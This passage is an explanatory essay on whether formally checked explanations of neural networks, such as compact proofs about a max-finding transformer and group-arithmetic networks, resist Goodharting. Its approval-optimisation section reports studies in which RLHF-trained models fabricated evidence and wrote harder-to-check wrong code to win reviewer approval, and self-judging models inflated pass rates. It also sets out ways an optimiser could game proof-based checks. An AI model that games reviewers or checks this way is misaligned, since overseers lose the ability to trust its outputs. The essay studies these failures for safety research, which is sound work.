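# Do formally checked explanations of neural networks resist Goodharting?

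## What a formal check of an explanation is and how it could be gamed

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into lists of numbers, then combines those numbers through many steps of arithmetic, using fixed values called weights, to produce an output, such as a guess at the next word. An automatic training process sets the weights. Nobody writes the procedure that the network carries out, and in a large network nobody can simply read it from the weights. A mechanistic explanation is a claim about which parts of the network produce a behaviour, and by what computation.

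People often judge such a claim by asking whether it makes sense and fits the examples they have looked at. A formal check instead tests the claim by a fixed procedure that doesn't rely on human judgement, such as a statistical test, a verification program or a mathematical proof. Formal checks are appealing largely because people hope they resist Goodharting, which means optimising a measure until it no longer tracks what people wanted it to measure. How well they resist it depends on what the optimisation acts on.

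### A network that finds the largest number

In the AXRP podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Jason Gross, who works on interpretability and software verification, describes a network that receives a few numbers and has to output the largest. The network is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with only one layer. Each number enters as a token, the unit of input for a transformer. The values the network computes between input and output are its activations. Its main component is an attention head, which scores every token, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and passes on a mix of the tokens in those proportions.

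In Gross's explanation of this network, one direction in each token's activations encodes the size of the number, the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, and the network copies the number with the most weight to the output. Given 3, 17, 8 and 5, nearly all the weight should fall on 17, so the network outputs 17.

This is a much stronger claim than "the network computes the maximum", which may be true but omits the mechanism. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) require a valid mechanistic explanation to be about the model itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace a step-by-step causal chain and make testable predictions. Gross's account meets these requirements. For instance, it predicts that changing the 3 to a 6 will not change the output, and that forcing the attention weight onto the 8 will make the network output 8.

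Testing the prediction about the 8 requires intervening inside the network, most commonly by ablation, which means replacing part of the network's activity to see whether its behaviour changes. In larger networks, researchers use ablation to look for a circuit, a subset of the components that they claim produces a behaviour. If they can scramble everything outside the subset and the behaviour persists, they have some evidence for the claim.

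Individual units in large language models rarely match one recognisable concept, so researchers often train a stand-in network, usually a sparse autoencoder, and interpret that instead. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the autoencoder reconstructs a list of activations through a wider hidden layer, under a constraint that keeps most of that layer inactive at any moment. Researchers treat the few active units, called sparse features, as a dictionary of concepts, and a person or a model gives each one a label such as "refusal". The dictionary depends on the autoencoder's training text. The paper cites a case in which a refusal feature found in chat-formatted text failed to carry over to ordinary web text.

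### Goodhart's law and its four forms

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) starts from the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that produce this effect, all of which have counterparts in judging explanations.

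Regressional Goodhart requires only a noisy score. If the score is M = G + ε, where G is the true quality and ε is random error, then choosing the candidate with the highest M selects partly for high G and partly for high ε, so the winner's true quality will on average fall short of its score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. A researcher who generates a thousand explanations and keeps the one that reviewers like best has the same problem, even if the reviewers are honest and unbiased.

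In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches cases where the old relationship between score and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design tolerance. Similarly, clarity may indicate truth fairly well among explanations that colleagues write in good faith, but poorly among the strange candidates that an automated search finds.

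Causal Goodhart happens when someone acts on the measure, or on something correlated with it, without advancing the goal. For example, a teacher can raise students' grades by altering them, without teaching the students anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example closer to AI. If longer answers are often better because informative answers tend to be long, a scoring model may learn to reward length, and optimising for its score then produces padded answers. Adding diagrams to an explanation could likewise raise its score without making it a better explanation.

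Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent that has its own goals and responds to the measure. The standard example is the story of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which gave people a reason to breed them. An AI system that receives reward whenever a reviewer accepts its explanation could be such an agent.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak version of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong version, in which it does harm. They prove that the difference depends on the tails of the discrepancy between measure and goal. On this analysis, a measure that is usually right but occasionally wrong by a huge margin is more dangerous than one that is often slightly wrong. Manheim and Garrabrant add that the effects grow with the optimisation power applied to the measure, so the problem becomes more pressing as AI systems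 take over the search for explanations.

### What happens when approval is the target

People struggle to judge mechanistic explanations because they see only a story and a few examples, and cannot rerun the computation in their heads. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite published explanations that seemed plausible but turned out to be incomplete or confabulated, and two research teams whose accounts of the same model contradict each other. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that even grading an AI's explanations against those written by human experts can hide that the AI memorised earlier analyses or relied on superficial cues.

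The best controlled evidence on optimising for approval comes from question answering and programming, where the truth is known. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a language model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Because human ratings are expensive, the method trains against a cheaper imitation of them. The team trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the outputs. The readers had three minutes per answer, and the students had ten minutes per program.

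Approval rose by 9.4 and 6.0 percentage points on the questions, under two versions of the reward, and by 14.3 points on the programs, but correctness barely changed. The clearest figure is the rate at which people accepted wrong outputs, measured only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. On questions, it rose from 46.7% to 70.2% under a general reward and from 41.0% to 65.1% under one built for the task. On programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. After training, the model supported its wrong answers with better fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments. Its wrong programs were harder to read, so reviewers relied on small tests of their own, which the programs often passed.

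Lazy reviewing does not explain this, since the programming reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs and wrote slightly more tests. The time limits do matter, but Wen and colleagues did not vary them or the reviewers' skill. The case against training on approval rests on their control experiment. When they trained on true correctness instead, the models improved at the task and misled people far less often when wrong.

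A direct successor replaces the human reviewers with AI judges. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a language model answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers without an answer key, and train on its own verdicts. The share of answers that the judge accepted climbed from 0.72 to 0.94 while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. If a is the accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m the share of right answers that it rejects, then the gap between the judge's pass rate and the truth is

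(1 − a)f − am,

which can never exceed 1 − a. A model that is nearly always right leaves a corrupt judge little to be wrong about. A model at the edge of its ability leaves a lot, and here training took the gap to 0.74 out of a possible 0.80.

A panel of judges from three model families still passed 55% of the wrong answers, even though it accepted an answer only when all three agreed. Two other changes worked. Rewarding exact matches with the correct answer produced no inflation, and making the judge write its own answer before assessing the candidate cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 0.719 to 0.012. Zhou deliberately suppressed the model's reasoning to keep accuracy low, and two of five repeat runs with a different model showed no inflation, so the experiment shows that the failure can be severe but doesn't estimate how common it is.

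Persuasion experiments from October 2026 also gave mixed results. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), rewarding a model only for shifting a receiver's belief raised its fabricated claims from about one per game to more than six. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), which measured attitude change in human participants, found that training on persuasive text made a model more persuasive but that further optimisation on preferences brought no additional gain. Optimising a measure does not always exploit its flaws. When it does, according to *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), this is because the score is easiest to raise where the judge and the truth diverge. The fixes that worked in those experiments restricted what the optimiser could do; rewording the judge's instructions did not help.

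Mathematics problems have an answer key, and mechanistic explanations do not. Formal checks are an attempt to supply something that plays the same part.

### From sampled tests to proofs

The formal checks that require the least computation are sampled causal tests. A program draws inputs at random, replaces the network activity that the explanation treats as irrelevant, and measures how much of the network's behaviour remains. Causal scrubbing is the best-known method. It estimates how well the explanation holds on typical inputs, but the sample can easily miss a rare input on which the explanation fails badly.

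A verifier covers whole ranges of inputs at once. The basic technique, interval bound propagation, replaces each number in the network with an interval that must contain it and pushes the intervals through the arithmetic. If x lies between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 1, then 3x − y must lie between 2 and 6. The intervals tend to widen at every layer, and after enough layers the guaranteed bound on the quantity of interest can become vacuous, meaning true but too loose to be useful. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) brings provable guarantees to the automated search for circuits.

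Full proofs are among the most demanding formal checks. The theorem statement specifies a property, the inputs it covers and the score it bounds, for example "this network's accuracy over all lists of four numbers is at least 90%". Anyone can prove such a statement by running the network on every input. Gross is interested in compact proofs, which take much less computation to check than running every input, and which can only achieve this by exploiting how the network works.

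Verifiers and proofs are meant to be sound, which means that whatever a checker certifies is true as stated. Let A be a network's true accuracy and B(E) the accuracy that a sound checker certifies with the help of explanation E. Then B(E) ≤ A for every E, even one designed to mislead. Searching over a billion explanations can therefore raise B(E) towards A but never above it. Human approval has no such limit, as the studies above show. Sampled tests fall between proofs and human approval. If a false explanation has a one per cent chance of passing, someone who tries a thousand of them should expect about ten to pass, unless the tester tightens the threshold to allow for the number of attempts.

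A sound check can prove something irrelevant. For example, "accuracy is at least 0%" is true of every network. The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues provides a less trivial example. A program earned the training reward by passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark, which was checked automatically, so no judge could be fooled. The model learned to pass those tests, but its programs were hardly more correct, because correctness meant passing every test, an average of 34 per problem. In terms of M = G + ε, a proof removes the error between the certificate and the theorem but leaves any error between the theorem and what people cared about.

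### The case for proofs as a target

Gross says on AXRP that one reason to want proofs is to give a very powerful optimiser "a solid target that it can't Goodhart against", and then to extract understanding from whatever it produces. He contrasts proofs with an OpenAI project in which one language model labelled the neurons of another. He admires that work but finds it hard to say how far anyone should trust the labels. A proof can be graded numerically on how tight its bound is, which measures faithfulness (how closely the explanation matches the computation the network performs), and on how short it is, which measures how much the explanation compresses.

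Both numbers are necessary. As Gross points out, under a test of faithfulness alone, "the whole network" is an excellent explanation of the network, because it matches perfectly even though it explains nothing. Measuring the proof's length penalises that answer, because a proof that uses the whole network takes as much computation as running the network on every input.

The argument is strong for a fixed network and a fixed theorem. It is weaker when either can change, and Gross does not claim otherwise. He thinks that the more compact a proof is, the less one needs to worry about Goodharting on the theorem statement, because a very short proof of even a crude safety property should reveal the parts of the model that matter for the intended property. This reasoning relies on a general link between compression and generalisation, which Gross himself calls a "trend/pattern/claim/hypothesis".

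### Where pressure can enter

Optimisation pressure can act on a formally checked explanation at five places. The most obvious is the author, a person or an AI system searching for an explanation that will pass the check. The author cannot fake a sound proof of a fixed statement, but has more room to game sampled tests and methods that let the author choose how to translate a network's activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm.

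The network itself can also change. Gross advises projects that fine-tune networks to suppress their leftover noise so that proofs about them become feasible. Any resulting certificate is true of the fine-tuned network. But training that rewards passing the check may produce a network that has become easy to verify without improving in the way the check was supposed to indicate.

The theorem statement can also be gamed, because whoever writes it, under pressure to have something proved, will be drawn to properties that are easy to prove. There is a similar temptation to lower the standard of proof, because full proofs about large models take so many resources. Gross would welcome probabilistic versions, which sample the parts of the network that are hard to prove things about, but each such relaxation weakens the guarantee that made proofs attractive.

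Labels are the last place where a formally checked explanation can be gamed, and the easiest to overlook. A proof can refer to a component as "unit 17" throughout, so it doesn't check the name a person later gives that unit. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model with a neuron that makes it choose the masculine form in Spanish, trained on text in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. On such text, "doctor" and "male" would fit the neuron equally well, and no causal test on that text could distinguish between the two labels. The label "doctor" would mean that the model infers gender from profession, which is a bias, while "male" would mean that it only marks the gender of the person in the sentence.

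## Short proofs about a transformer that finds the largest number

The argument for using proofs as a target is strongest when the network and the theorem stay fixed and only the explanation can change. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied this case in a transformer that finds the largest of a few numbers. They chose this simple task to find out whether formal reasoning about a trained transformer could take less computation than running it on every possible input.

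### The networks and how they work

Every input is a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, with repeats allowed, so there are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible lists. With longer lists, Gross and colleagues could not feasibly have run a network on every possible list. The network represents each number in the list, or token, as 32 values. The team trained 151 networks from different random starting points, known as seeds, each on 384,000 random lists, less than 2.5% of the total. On average, the trained networks give the right answer on 99.92% of all lists.

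The network's computation has three parts. An attention part compares the last number in the list with every number and sets how much attention each one receives. A copying part turns the attended numbers into scores for the 64 possible answers. A direct path, which bypasses the attention head, adds to these scores based on the last number. The network's answer is the number with the highest score.

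The attention scores form a table, with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number that could be attended to. In all 151 networks, one pattern accounts for nearly all of this table, with the score rising steadily with the column's number and hardly depending on the row. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so in the list 3, 17, 8, 5, the 17 gets tens of thousands of times as much attention as the 8. The copying piece then passes on the attended number, although it becomes unreliable for numbers below about seven. Only about 0.01% of lists consist entirely of such small numbers, so this barely affects accuracy.

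### What the team proves, and how they measure a proof

All of the theorems have the same form. Let M be the network, t a list drawn from some distribution D of inputs, and f a rule for scoring the network's answer. The theorem says that

average of f(correct answer, M(t)) over D ≥ b

for some number b. In these experiments f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and D gives every list the same probability, so the left side is simply the network's accuracy.

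A proof consists of a computation, C, that takes a network's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument, Q, that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights. Running C on a network gives the b for that network. Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), a set of slides from the same project, illustrates this with the brute-force proof. In that proof, C is a few lines of code that run the network on every list and count the right answers, and Q is trivial because C returns the accuracy by definition.

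The team measures the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations needed to run C, and by how fast that number grows with the vocabulary, the set of possible tokens. They ignore the length of Q because it is tiny compared with a full record of C's arithmetic. Time spent looking for a proof doesn't count toward its length, as Gross explains on AXRP. The tightness of a proof is b divided by the true accuracy.

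These two measurements are only meaningful relative to a baseline. Someone who understands nothing about the network can certify 0% accuracy with no computation, or 50% by running the network on half of the lists, chosen from those it gets right. Without such understanding, certified accuracy therefore rises in a straight line with computation until it reaches the true accuracy. By this measure, an explanation is useful to the extent that it certifies higher accuracy than the baseline with the same computation.

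### Pessimal ablation

Ordinary ablation replaces a part's activity with zeros, an average, or values from another input. The attention scores in these networks depend slightly on where in the list a number stands. When Gross and colleagues set that dependence to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%, so position is irrelevant by the usual standard.

That result concerns one replacement, but a proof has to cover whatever the part does on every input. The team therefore uses pessimal ablation, which replaces the unexplained part with the values that would most harm the network's performance. If the network would still answer correctly with those values, it must also answer correctly with the part's real values, which can't be more harmful.

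The worst case may be one that never arises. If the prover lets attention go anywhere, then in the worst case it all goes to the wrong number, and the certified accuracy is 0%. To get a useful bound, the prover has to rule out such cases, and do so with little computation. On AXRP, Gross compares this to explaining how a person grows, where one must describe the growth processes and also go through all the poisons that could kill the person and show that nothing in the body acts like them. He thinks mechanistic interpretability spends little time on ruling things out in this way.

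### Three ways to avoid checking every list

The table gives results for four of the team's 102 proof strategies, averaged over the 151 networks. Operation counts are rounded to the nearest power of two.

| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy | What the prover uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | Nothing about the mechanism |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | Attending to one token settles the answer |
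| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | Attention rises with the number, whatever the last token is |
| Quadratic, for attention and the direct path | 2²¹ | 0.283 | Each weight matrix has a few dominant patterns |

The cubic proof is so called because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, while brute force on lists of four grows with the fifth power. It checks only "pure" lists, which contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other value. Take the list 5, 9, 40, 12, where the network should answer 40. The gap between a wrong answer's score and the right one's is partly an average of contributions from the four numbers, weighted by attention. Replacing the 9 with a second 5, or the 5 with a second 9, gives the pure lists 5, 5, 40, 12 and 9, 9, 40, 12. Gross and colleagues prove that the averages for these two lists lie on either side of the original's.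 If the network gets both pure lists right, even under the worst assumptions about position, it must get the original list right too.

This saves a lot of work. Suppose that the largest number is 40, the last is 12, and 40 appears only once. There are 3 places for the 40 and 40 possible values for each of the other two numbers, so 3 × 40 × 40 = 4,800 lists fit the description. The prover needs only 40 checks, one for each value that the other two numbers could share. If two of those checks failed, the prover would count 3 × 38 × 38 = 4,332 lists as correct and the rest as wrong, including any that the network gets right.

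The whole proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force and still certifies 95.3% accuracy. On the straight-line baseline, the same amount of computation would certify about 0.00002%. The advantage grows with longer lists. For lists of twenty numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, around 2⁷⁰ times as many as it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The cubic proof certified an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

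A proof can certify high accuracy with little understanding of the network. According to Gross on AXRP, the only insight needed is that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single token. The prover doesn't need to know how the network finds that token. The team therefore also asks how short the proof can get.

A sub-cubic proof can't check every combination of largest number, last number and third value, so it uses the mechanism to group cases. Attention rises with the number almost regardless of the last token, so any number well below the largest gets very little attention, and its exact value hardly matters. The prover picks a gap, typically between 1 and 5, and treats all numbers at least that far below the largest as one case, assuming the worst member of the group. If the runner-up is closer than that, the proof counts the list as a wrong answer. For the network that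 the team examined most closely, this alone loses about 6.9% of lists.

Most of the remaining loss comes from combining worst cases that can't happen together. Suppose one part of the network adds k to a wrong answer's score and another part subtracts the same k, where k depends on the last number and ranges from 0 to 100. The total is always 0, but a prover who takes the worst case of each part separately gets 100, by assuming one last number for the addition and a different one for the subtraction. The team moves the average behaviour of one part into the other before taking worst cases, so that terms like these cancel. Without this step, the sub-cubic bound drops from 0.702 to 0.349.

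The quadratic version also avoids multiplying together the weight matrices (tables of weights) that determine attention and the direct path. The computation needed to check those two parts therefore grows only in proportion to the number of weights involved, though at this network's size the saving is too small to show up in the rounded operation counts. The copying part still requires a full multiplication because the team found no faster way to bound it. This version certifies an accuracy of only 28.3%, and nearly all of the drop comes from one source.

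### Structureless noise

The attention table is the product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues extract the strongest patterns from each, leaving four matrices of small, random-looking numbers that they call structureless noise. To prove that this noise doesn't disturb attention, they need to bound the largest difference between any two entries in the same row of the four noise matrices' product, because that is how far the noise can shift attention from one number towards another.

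In a February 2024 talk, *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross works through this for one network. Multiplying everything out shows that the largest difference is about 1.85. Increasing a number by one raises its attention score by about 7, so the noise is about a quarter as large and is harmless. But multiplying everything out is the computation that the shorter proof is meant to avoid.

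The methods that need less computation estimate how much each matrix can stretch a list of numbers, then combine the estimates. This gives a bound of 10.7 if the four matrices are multiplied together first. If they are kept separate, their maximum stretches are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, which multiply to about 30 and lead to a bound of 43, or six steps. Measuring each matrix's size by the square root of the sum of its squared entries takes even less computation, but gives a bound of about 2,732. That is several times the whole difference in attention score between 0 and 63, so the proof can't rule out that the noise sends attention anywhere. The best of the methods that need less computation gives a bound of 5.67, but it still multiplies some of the matrices together.

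The bounds grow so fast because they multiply the matrices' largest stretches together, which is accurate only when the matrices line up, so that the direction one matrix stretches most is also the direction the next one stretches most. In this network they don't line up, but knowing that without multiplying them would require an explanation of why, and nobody has one. Gross and colleagues found another method that is fast enough for the quadratic proof and gives a bound of 97. Switching to it from the partly multiplied version cut the same network's certified accuracy from 63.5% to 29.3%, though the network was as accurate as before.

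The leftovers have some structure. When the team replaced their entries with random values of the same typical size, the largest difference averaged 1.31. The real figure, 1.85, is about four standard deviations higher. The errors are bigger for large numbers, and the team suspects that this survived training because a large maximum usually exceeds the runner-up by a comfortable margin. The structure does no damage here, but a worst-case proof protects against this kind of structure, while an assumption of randomness would miss it. Compounding noise is one reason Gross doesn't expect useful proofs about commercial language models in their current form.

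### Two empty explanations

Gross designed the method with two degenerate explanations in mind, each of which would score well under some simpler way of grading. One is "run the whole network", which he called "100% useless for many applications" in his talk. The other is "it computes the maximum", which is short, and true if the network makes no mistakes, but leaves out the mechanism.

Proof length rules out the first strategy, which takes 2⁴⁷ operations, the most of all 102. Counting operations also closes a loophole that Gross raises on AXRP. If a grader counted components instead, an author could declare the entire network to be one component. An operation count includes everything that happens inside the component, so relabelling the network would not lower it.

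"It computes the maximum" fails for a different reason. It is the statement to be proved, so it can't also serve as the proof. Suppose C returned 100% without reading the weights. Q would then have to show that every possible network is perfectly accurate, which is false. A network that always answers 0, for example, is right about exactly one list in 16,777,216. C can't certify more than 0% without doing some work on the weights, and all of that work counts towards the proof's length.

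The two explanations therefore sit at opposite ends of the trade-off between length and tightness, and neither beats the straight-line baseline.

### How far the resistance goes

The gaps in the sub-cubic proof give the clearest evidence that a dishonest author couldn't inflate a certificate. Someone has to choose a gap for each kind of list, and the team's search for good gaps took longer than running the network on every input. The proof's length doesn't include this search, so an optimiser could search without limit. But the theorem holds for every choice of gaps, so although poor gaps lower the certified accuracy, no choice can raise it above the network's true accuracy.

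The same goes for choosing between strategies. The team tried 100 sub-cubic variants on each network and, in part of their analysis, kept the one with the best bound. This needs no correction, unlike repeated attempts at a sampled test, because the highest of 100 valid lower bounds is still a valid lower bound.

It is less certain that the winning proof is also the best explanation. The attention table is closer to a single pattern in some networks than in others, and proofs that rely on that pattern give tighter bounds where it fits better, as one would hope if tightness measures faithfulness. But even in the strategy where this trend is clearest, the pattern's fit explains only 41% of the variation in tightness. When the team pooled all the strategies, the relationship reversed, and proofs that used more understanding gave looser bounds because they were also more compressed. Anyone who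 wants to train an AI system to produce these proofs would have to combine length and tightness into a single reward, and the method doesn't specify how much tightness to give up for a shorter proof. If the reward weights them badly, the optimiser could drift towards one of the empty explanations.

The researchers' own work contains a mild example of a better score coming with a less readable explanation of the network. They write that the most mechanistic way to simplify the attention table would be to continue with the two directions that have a clear meaning, one for the size of a number and one for the last token. They got tighter bounds by instead extracting every strong pattern from all four matrices, which splits the table into 35 simple products and a remainder. They also noticed that the network encodes size almost linearly, but none of their proofs needed this fact, so they conclude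 that an automated search for compact proofs couldn't be expected to find it.

A certificate would still be true, but an optimiser would favour whatever shortens the proof, which may or may not be what a person wanted to learn. Encouragingly, the paper reports that shorter proofs tend to leave fewer of the network's free parameters unexplained, though the relationship is rough. It also reports that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about these networks.

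### What people still choose, and what they check by hand

People chose the score and the distribution of inputs used in the theorem. When the correct answer is 63, accuracy counts 62 and 0 as equally wrong. With every list equally likely, some failures also barely lower the score. A network that failed on every list containing only numbers below 16 would still score 99.6%, because only one list in 256 is like that. This matters for the real networks, which perform worst when the largest number is small.

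The method can be adapted to other input distributions and scores. The proofs divide the inputs into cases, bound the performance in each case and add up the results, so changing the distribution mostly means changing the weights in the sum. Gross and colleagues expect the brute-force and cubic proofs to extend easily to a score that takes the network's confidence into account, but the sub-cubic proof would need an additional bound for the lists it currently counts as failures. Any of these changes could make the bounds much looser, which adds to the temptation to choose a theorem that is easy to prove.

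The other weak point is Q. Soundness depends entirely on it, and Gross says on AXRP that the team wrote it "on pen and paper", although they could have used a proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step. The paper gives a detailed argument for the cubic proof, but the theorem that makes the sub-cubic computation valid gets only a one-line sketch, which is to apply the preceding results. Q also concerns exact real numbers, while C runs on a computer that rounds. Closing that gap would require bounding the rounding errors and subtracting them from b. The team thinks existing tools could do this and leaves it for later.

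These concerns are minor for the published research. The researchers had no reason to hide a mistake, and a single Q covers every network, so readers only have to check it once. The concerns would matter more if an AI system were rewarded for inventing new strategies, each with its own Q. A subtle error in Q could let C return more than the true accuracy, and the only safeguard would be a person reading a long mathematical argument and deciding whether it seemed right. The system would again be optimising for human approval, which the proofs were supposed to replace. In October 2024, the slides from the Topos Institute still listed translating these arguments into machine-checkable form as an open problem.

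## Rival explanations of group-arithmetic networks, graded by proof

The proofs about finding the largest number all drew on one team's explanation of the network. Choosing between explanations that different teams have published with good evidence is a harder test of the method. Small networks trained on group arithmetic provide such a test, because two teams had studied the same kind of network and described different mechanisms.

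### Adding on a clock and combining shuffles

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third. One member changes nothing when combined with any other, and every member has one that undoes it. One example is addition modulo 59, where the numbers run from 0 to 58 and then wrap round like hours on a clock, so 40 + 30 = 11. Another is S5, the 120 ways to shuffle five objects, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other.

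In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks to combine pairs of shuffles from S5. There are 14,400 possible pairs, and the training sample was 40% of that size. Each network has a single hidden layer of 128 units, or neurons. For shuffles x and y, the score of a possible answer z is

score(z) = bias(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) · ReLU(lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)).

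Here lᵢ(x) and rᵢ(y) are numbers neuron i has learned for the inputs x and y, ReLU replaces a negative total with zero, and uᵢ(z) is the neuron's weight for answer z. The network outputs the answer with the highest score. An explanation has to show why the learned numbers give the right answer the highest score.

### The two earlier accounts

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explains these networks using representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each member of the group, so that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix of their combination. On this account, the network turns x and y into matrices, multiplies them in the hidden layer, and compares the product with each candidate answer. In the main S5 network, two patterns predicted by the theory explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores. Keeping only those patterns cut the loss, a measure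 of error, by 70% on test data. Ablating the parts classed as noise did no harm, but ablating the parts central to the explanation ruined performance.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) instead explains the networks with cosets, equal-sized blocks that a group divides into. One coset of S5 contains every shuffle that moves the object in place 2 to place 4. On this account, each neuron is tied to one coset, and its two input numbers cancel when the combined shuffle belongs to that coset. When the combined shuffle lies outside the coset, the neuron can become active and favour the answers outside, so the network reaches its answer by elimination.

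Ayonrinde and Jaburi use these two conflicting accounts to argue that the field needs better criteria for choosing between explanations. Stander and colleagues had also supported their account with interventions on the network. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, that group has no cosets of the kind Stander and colleagues' account needs, so their account can't be true of those networks. The table gives average accuracy over 128 runs for each group.

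| Intervention | Combining shuffles (S5) | Adding modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the left and right input numbers | 1% | 3.85% |
| Flip the sign of the left numbers only | 0% | 0% |
| Flip the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The results follow the same pattern in both columns. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but a network passing them was weak evidence for it, because networks that can't use cosets also pass.

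### How the neurons work together

Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed. In its simplest form for S5, their formula amounts to comparing two places. Suppose shuffle y happens first and shuffle x second. The first place is where y puts the object that started in place j. The second is the place from which x moves an object to place i. If the two are the same, the combined shuffle moves the object from j to i.

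The network gives each of the five middle places a number. For each of the 25 combinations of j and i, at least one neuron takes the number of the place where x would need the object and subtracts the number of the place where y leaves it. If the places match, the difference is zero and the neuron stays inactive. If the difference is positive, the neuron lowers the score of every answer that moves j to i.

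The right answer never loses points this way, because the places match for all five of its moves. A wrong answer has some moves where they don't. Over its five moves, each middle place's number is added once and subtracted once, so the differences sum to zero. If they aren't all zero, at least one must be positive, and the wrong answer loses points. (This assumes that the five numbers are all different.)

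The penalty depends only on how the wrong answer differs from the right one, so a network that followed this procedure exactly would get every pair right by the same margin. The argument works only if all 25 combinations are present and use the same five numbers. The coset account correctly describes when a single neuron is inactive, but it doesn't require the neurons to share those numbers, so it can't rule out a network that would perform badly because its neurons are also nearly inactive on many other pairs.

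The earlier accounts are compatible as descriptions of single neurons. Wu and colleagues prove that if a neuron's input numbers fit both descriptions, those numbers must have the form the new account describes. Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learn one representation of S5 far more often than another whose matrices are the same size. The new account explains this difference, because the common representation needs at least 25 neurons and the rare one needs at least 100. This supports the new account independently of any proof.

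### Turning an account into a bound

To grade an account, Wu and colleagues write a program that takes in the network's weights and a label for the role the account gives each neuron. The program builds an idealised network that follows the account exactly and computes the margin by which the right answer wins for each pair of inputs. It then bounds how far the real network's scores can stray from the idealised ones. If the margin is larger than the possible deviation, the real network must also be right on that pair. The certified accuracy is the share of pairs that pass, and false labels can't inflate it because the program is sound.

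For the new account, running the idealised network once gives the margin for every pair. For the coset account, the program averages each neuron's numbers within each coset and uses the worst case for anything the account doesn't specify. The representation account has no similar shortcut because it treats the multiplication in the hidden layer as a black box, and the obvious way to check that multiplication is to run it on every pair.

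The coset program certified 0% accuracy for every network. The coset account ignores the bias term, so Wu and colleagues also trained networks without one, but the bounds were still vacuous. The program for the new account certified at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. It took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.20 seconds for brute force. The speedup is modest, but it should increase with the size of the group, because the running time of brute force grows with the cube of the group's size and that of the new program with the square.

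The new account also did badly on many networks. Its bound was near 100% for roughly half the networks and 0% for most of the rest, averaging 50.4%. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45% didn't fit the account. In some, the neurons didn't share the same numbers, and in others, some combinations were missing. The bound averaged 91.7% among networks with neither problem. Networks whose neurons didn't share numbers also tended to have higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that they had learned a poorer solution.

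All 100 networks fit both of the earlier descriptions of single neurons, so a test of those descriptions would have found nothing wrong. The researchers write that they found the gaps in their own understanding by trying and failing to get useful bounds. For some other groups, a larger share of networks departed from the account. The share was 78% for A5, which contains half of the shuffles in S5.

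A bound of 0% doesn't show that the coset account is false, and Wu and colleagues don't claim that it does. They suspect that some of their worst-case assumptions were needlessly strong, and they describe the step from an informal explanation to a rigorous bound as "itself informal, by necessity". That step leaves a lot of room for a weak technique to spoil the bound. On AXRP, Gross says that "essentially all" of the work in these proofs goes into error terms, while checking the idealised network takes very little computation. The stronger objection to the coset account as a full explanation is that it has identifiable omissions.

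### A network that approximates an integral

A bound can also be too loose when the explanation is largely right. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks that add two numbers modulo 59. Earlier researchers had found that such a network places each number on a circle, like an hour on a clock face, and averages the positions of the two inputs. It does this at several frequencies, each of which sets how far round the circle a number moves when it increases by one. The average of two points on a circle lies at half the sum of their angles, so the hidden layer has to double that angle to get the sum. Researchers had confirmed the doubling by running the layer on every input, but they didn't know how its 512 neurons did it.

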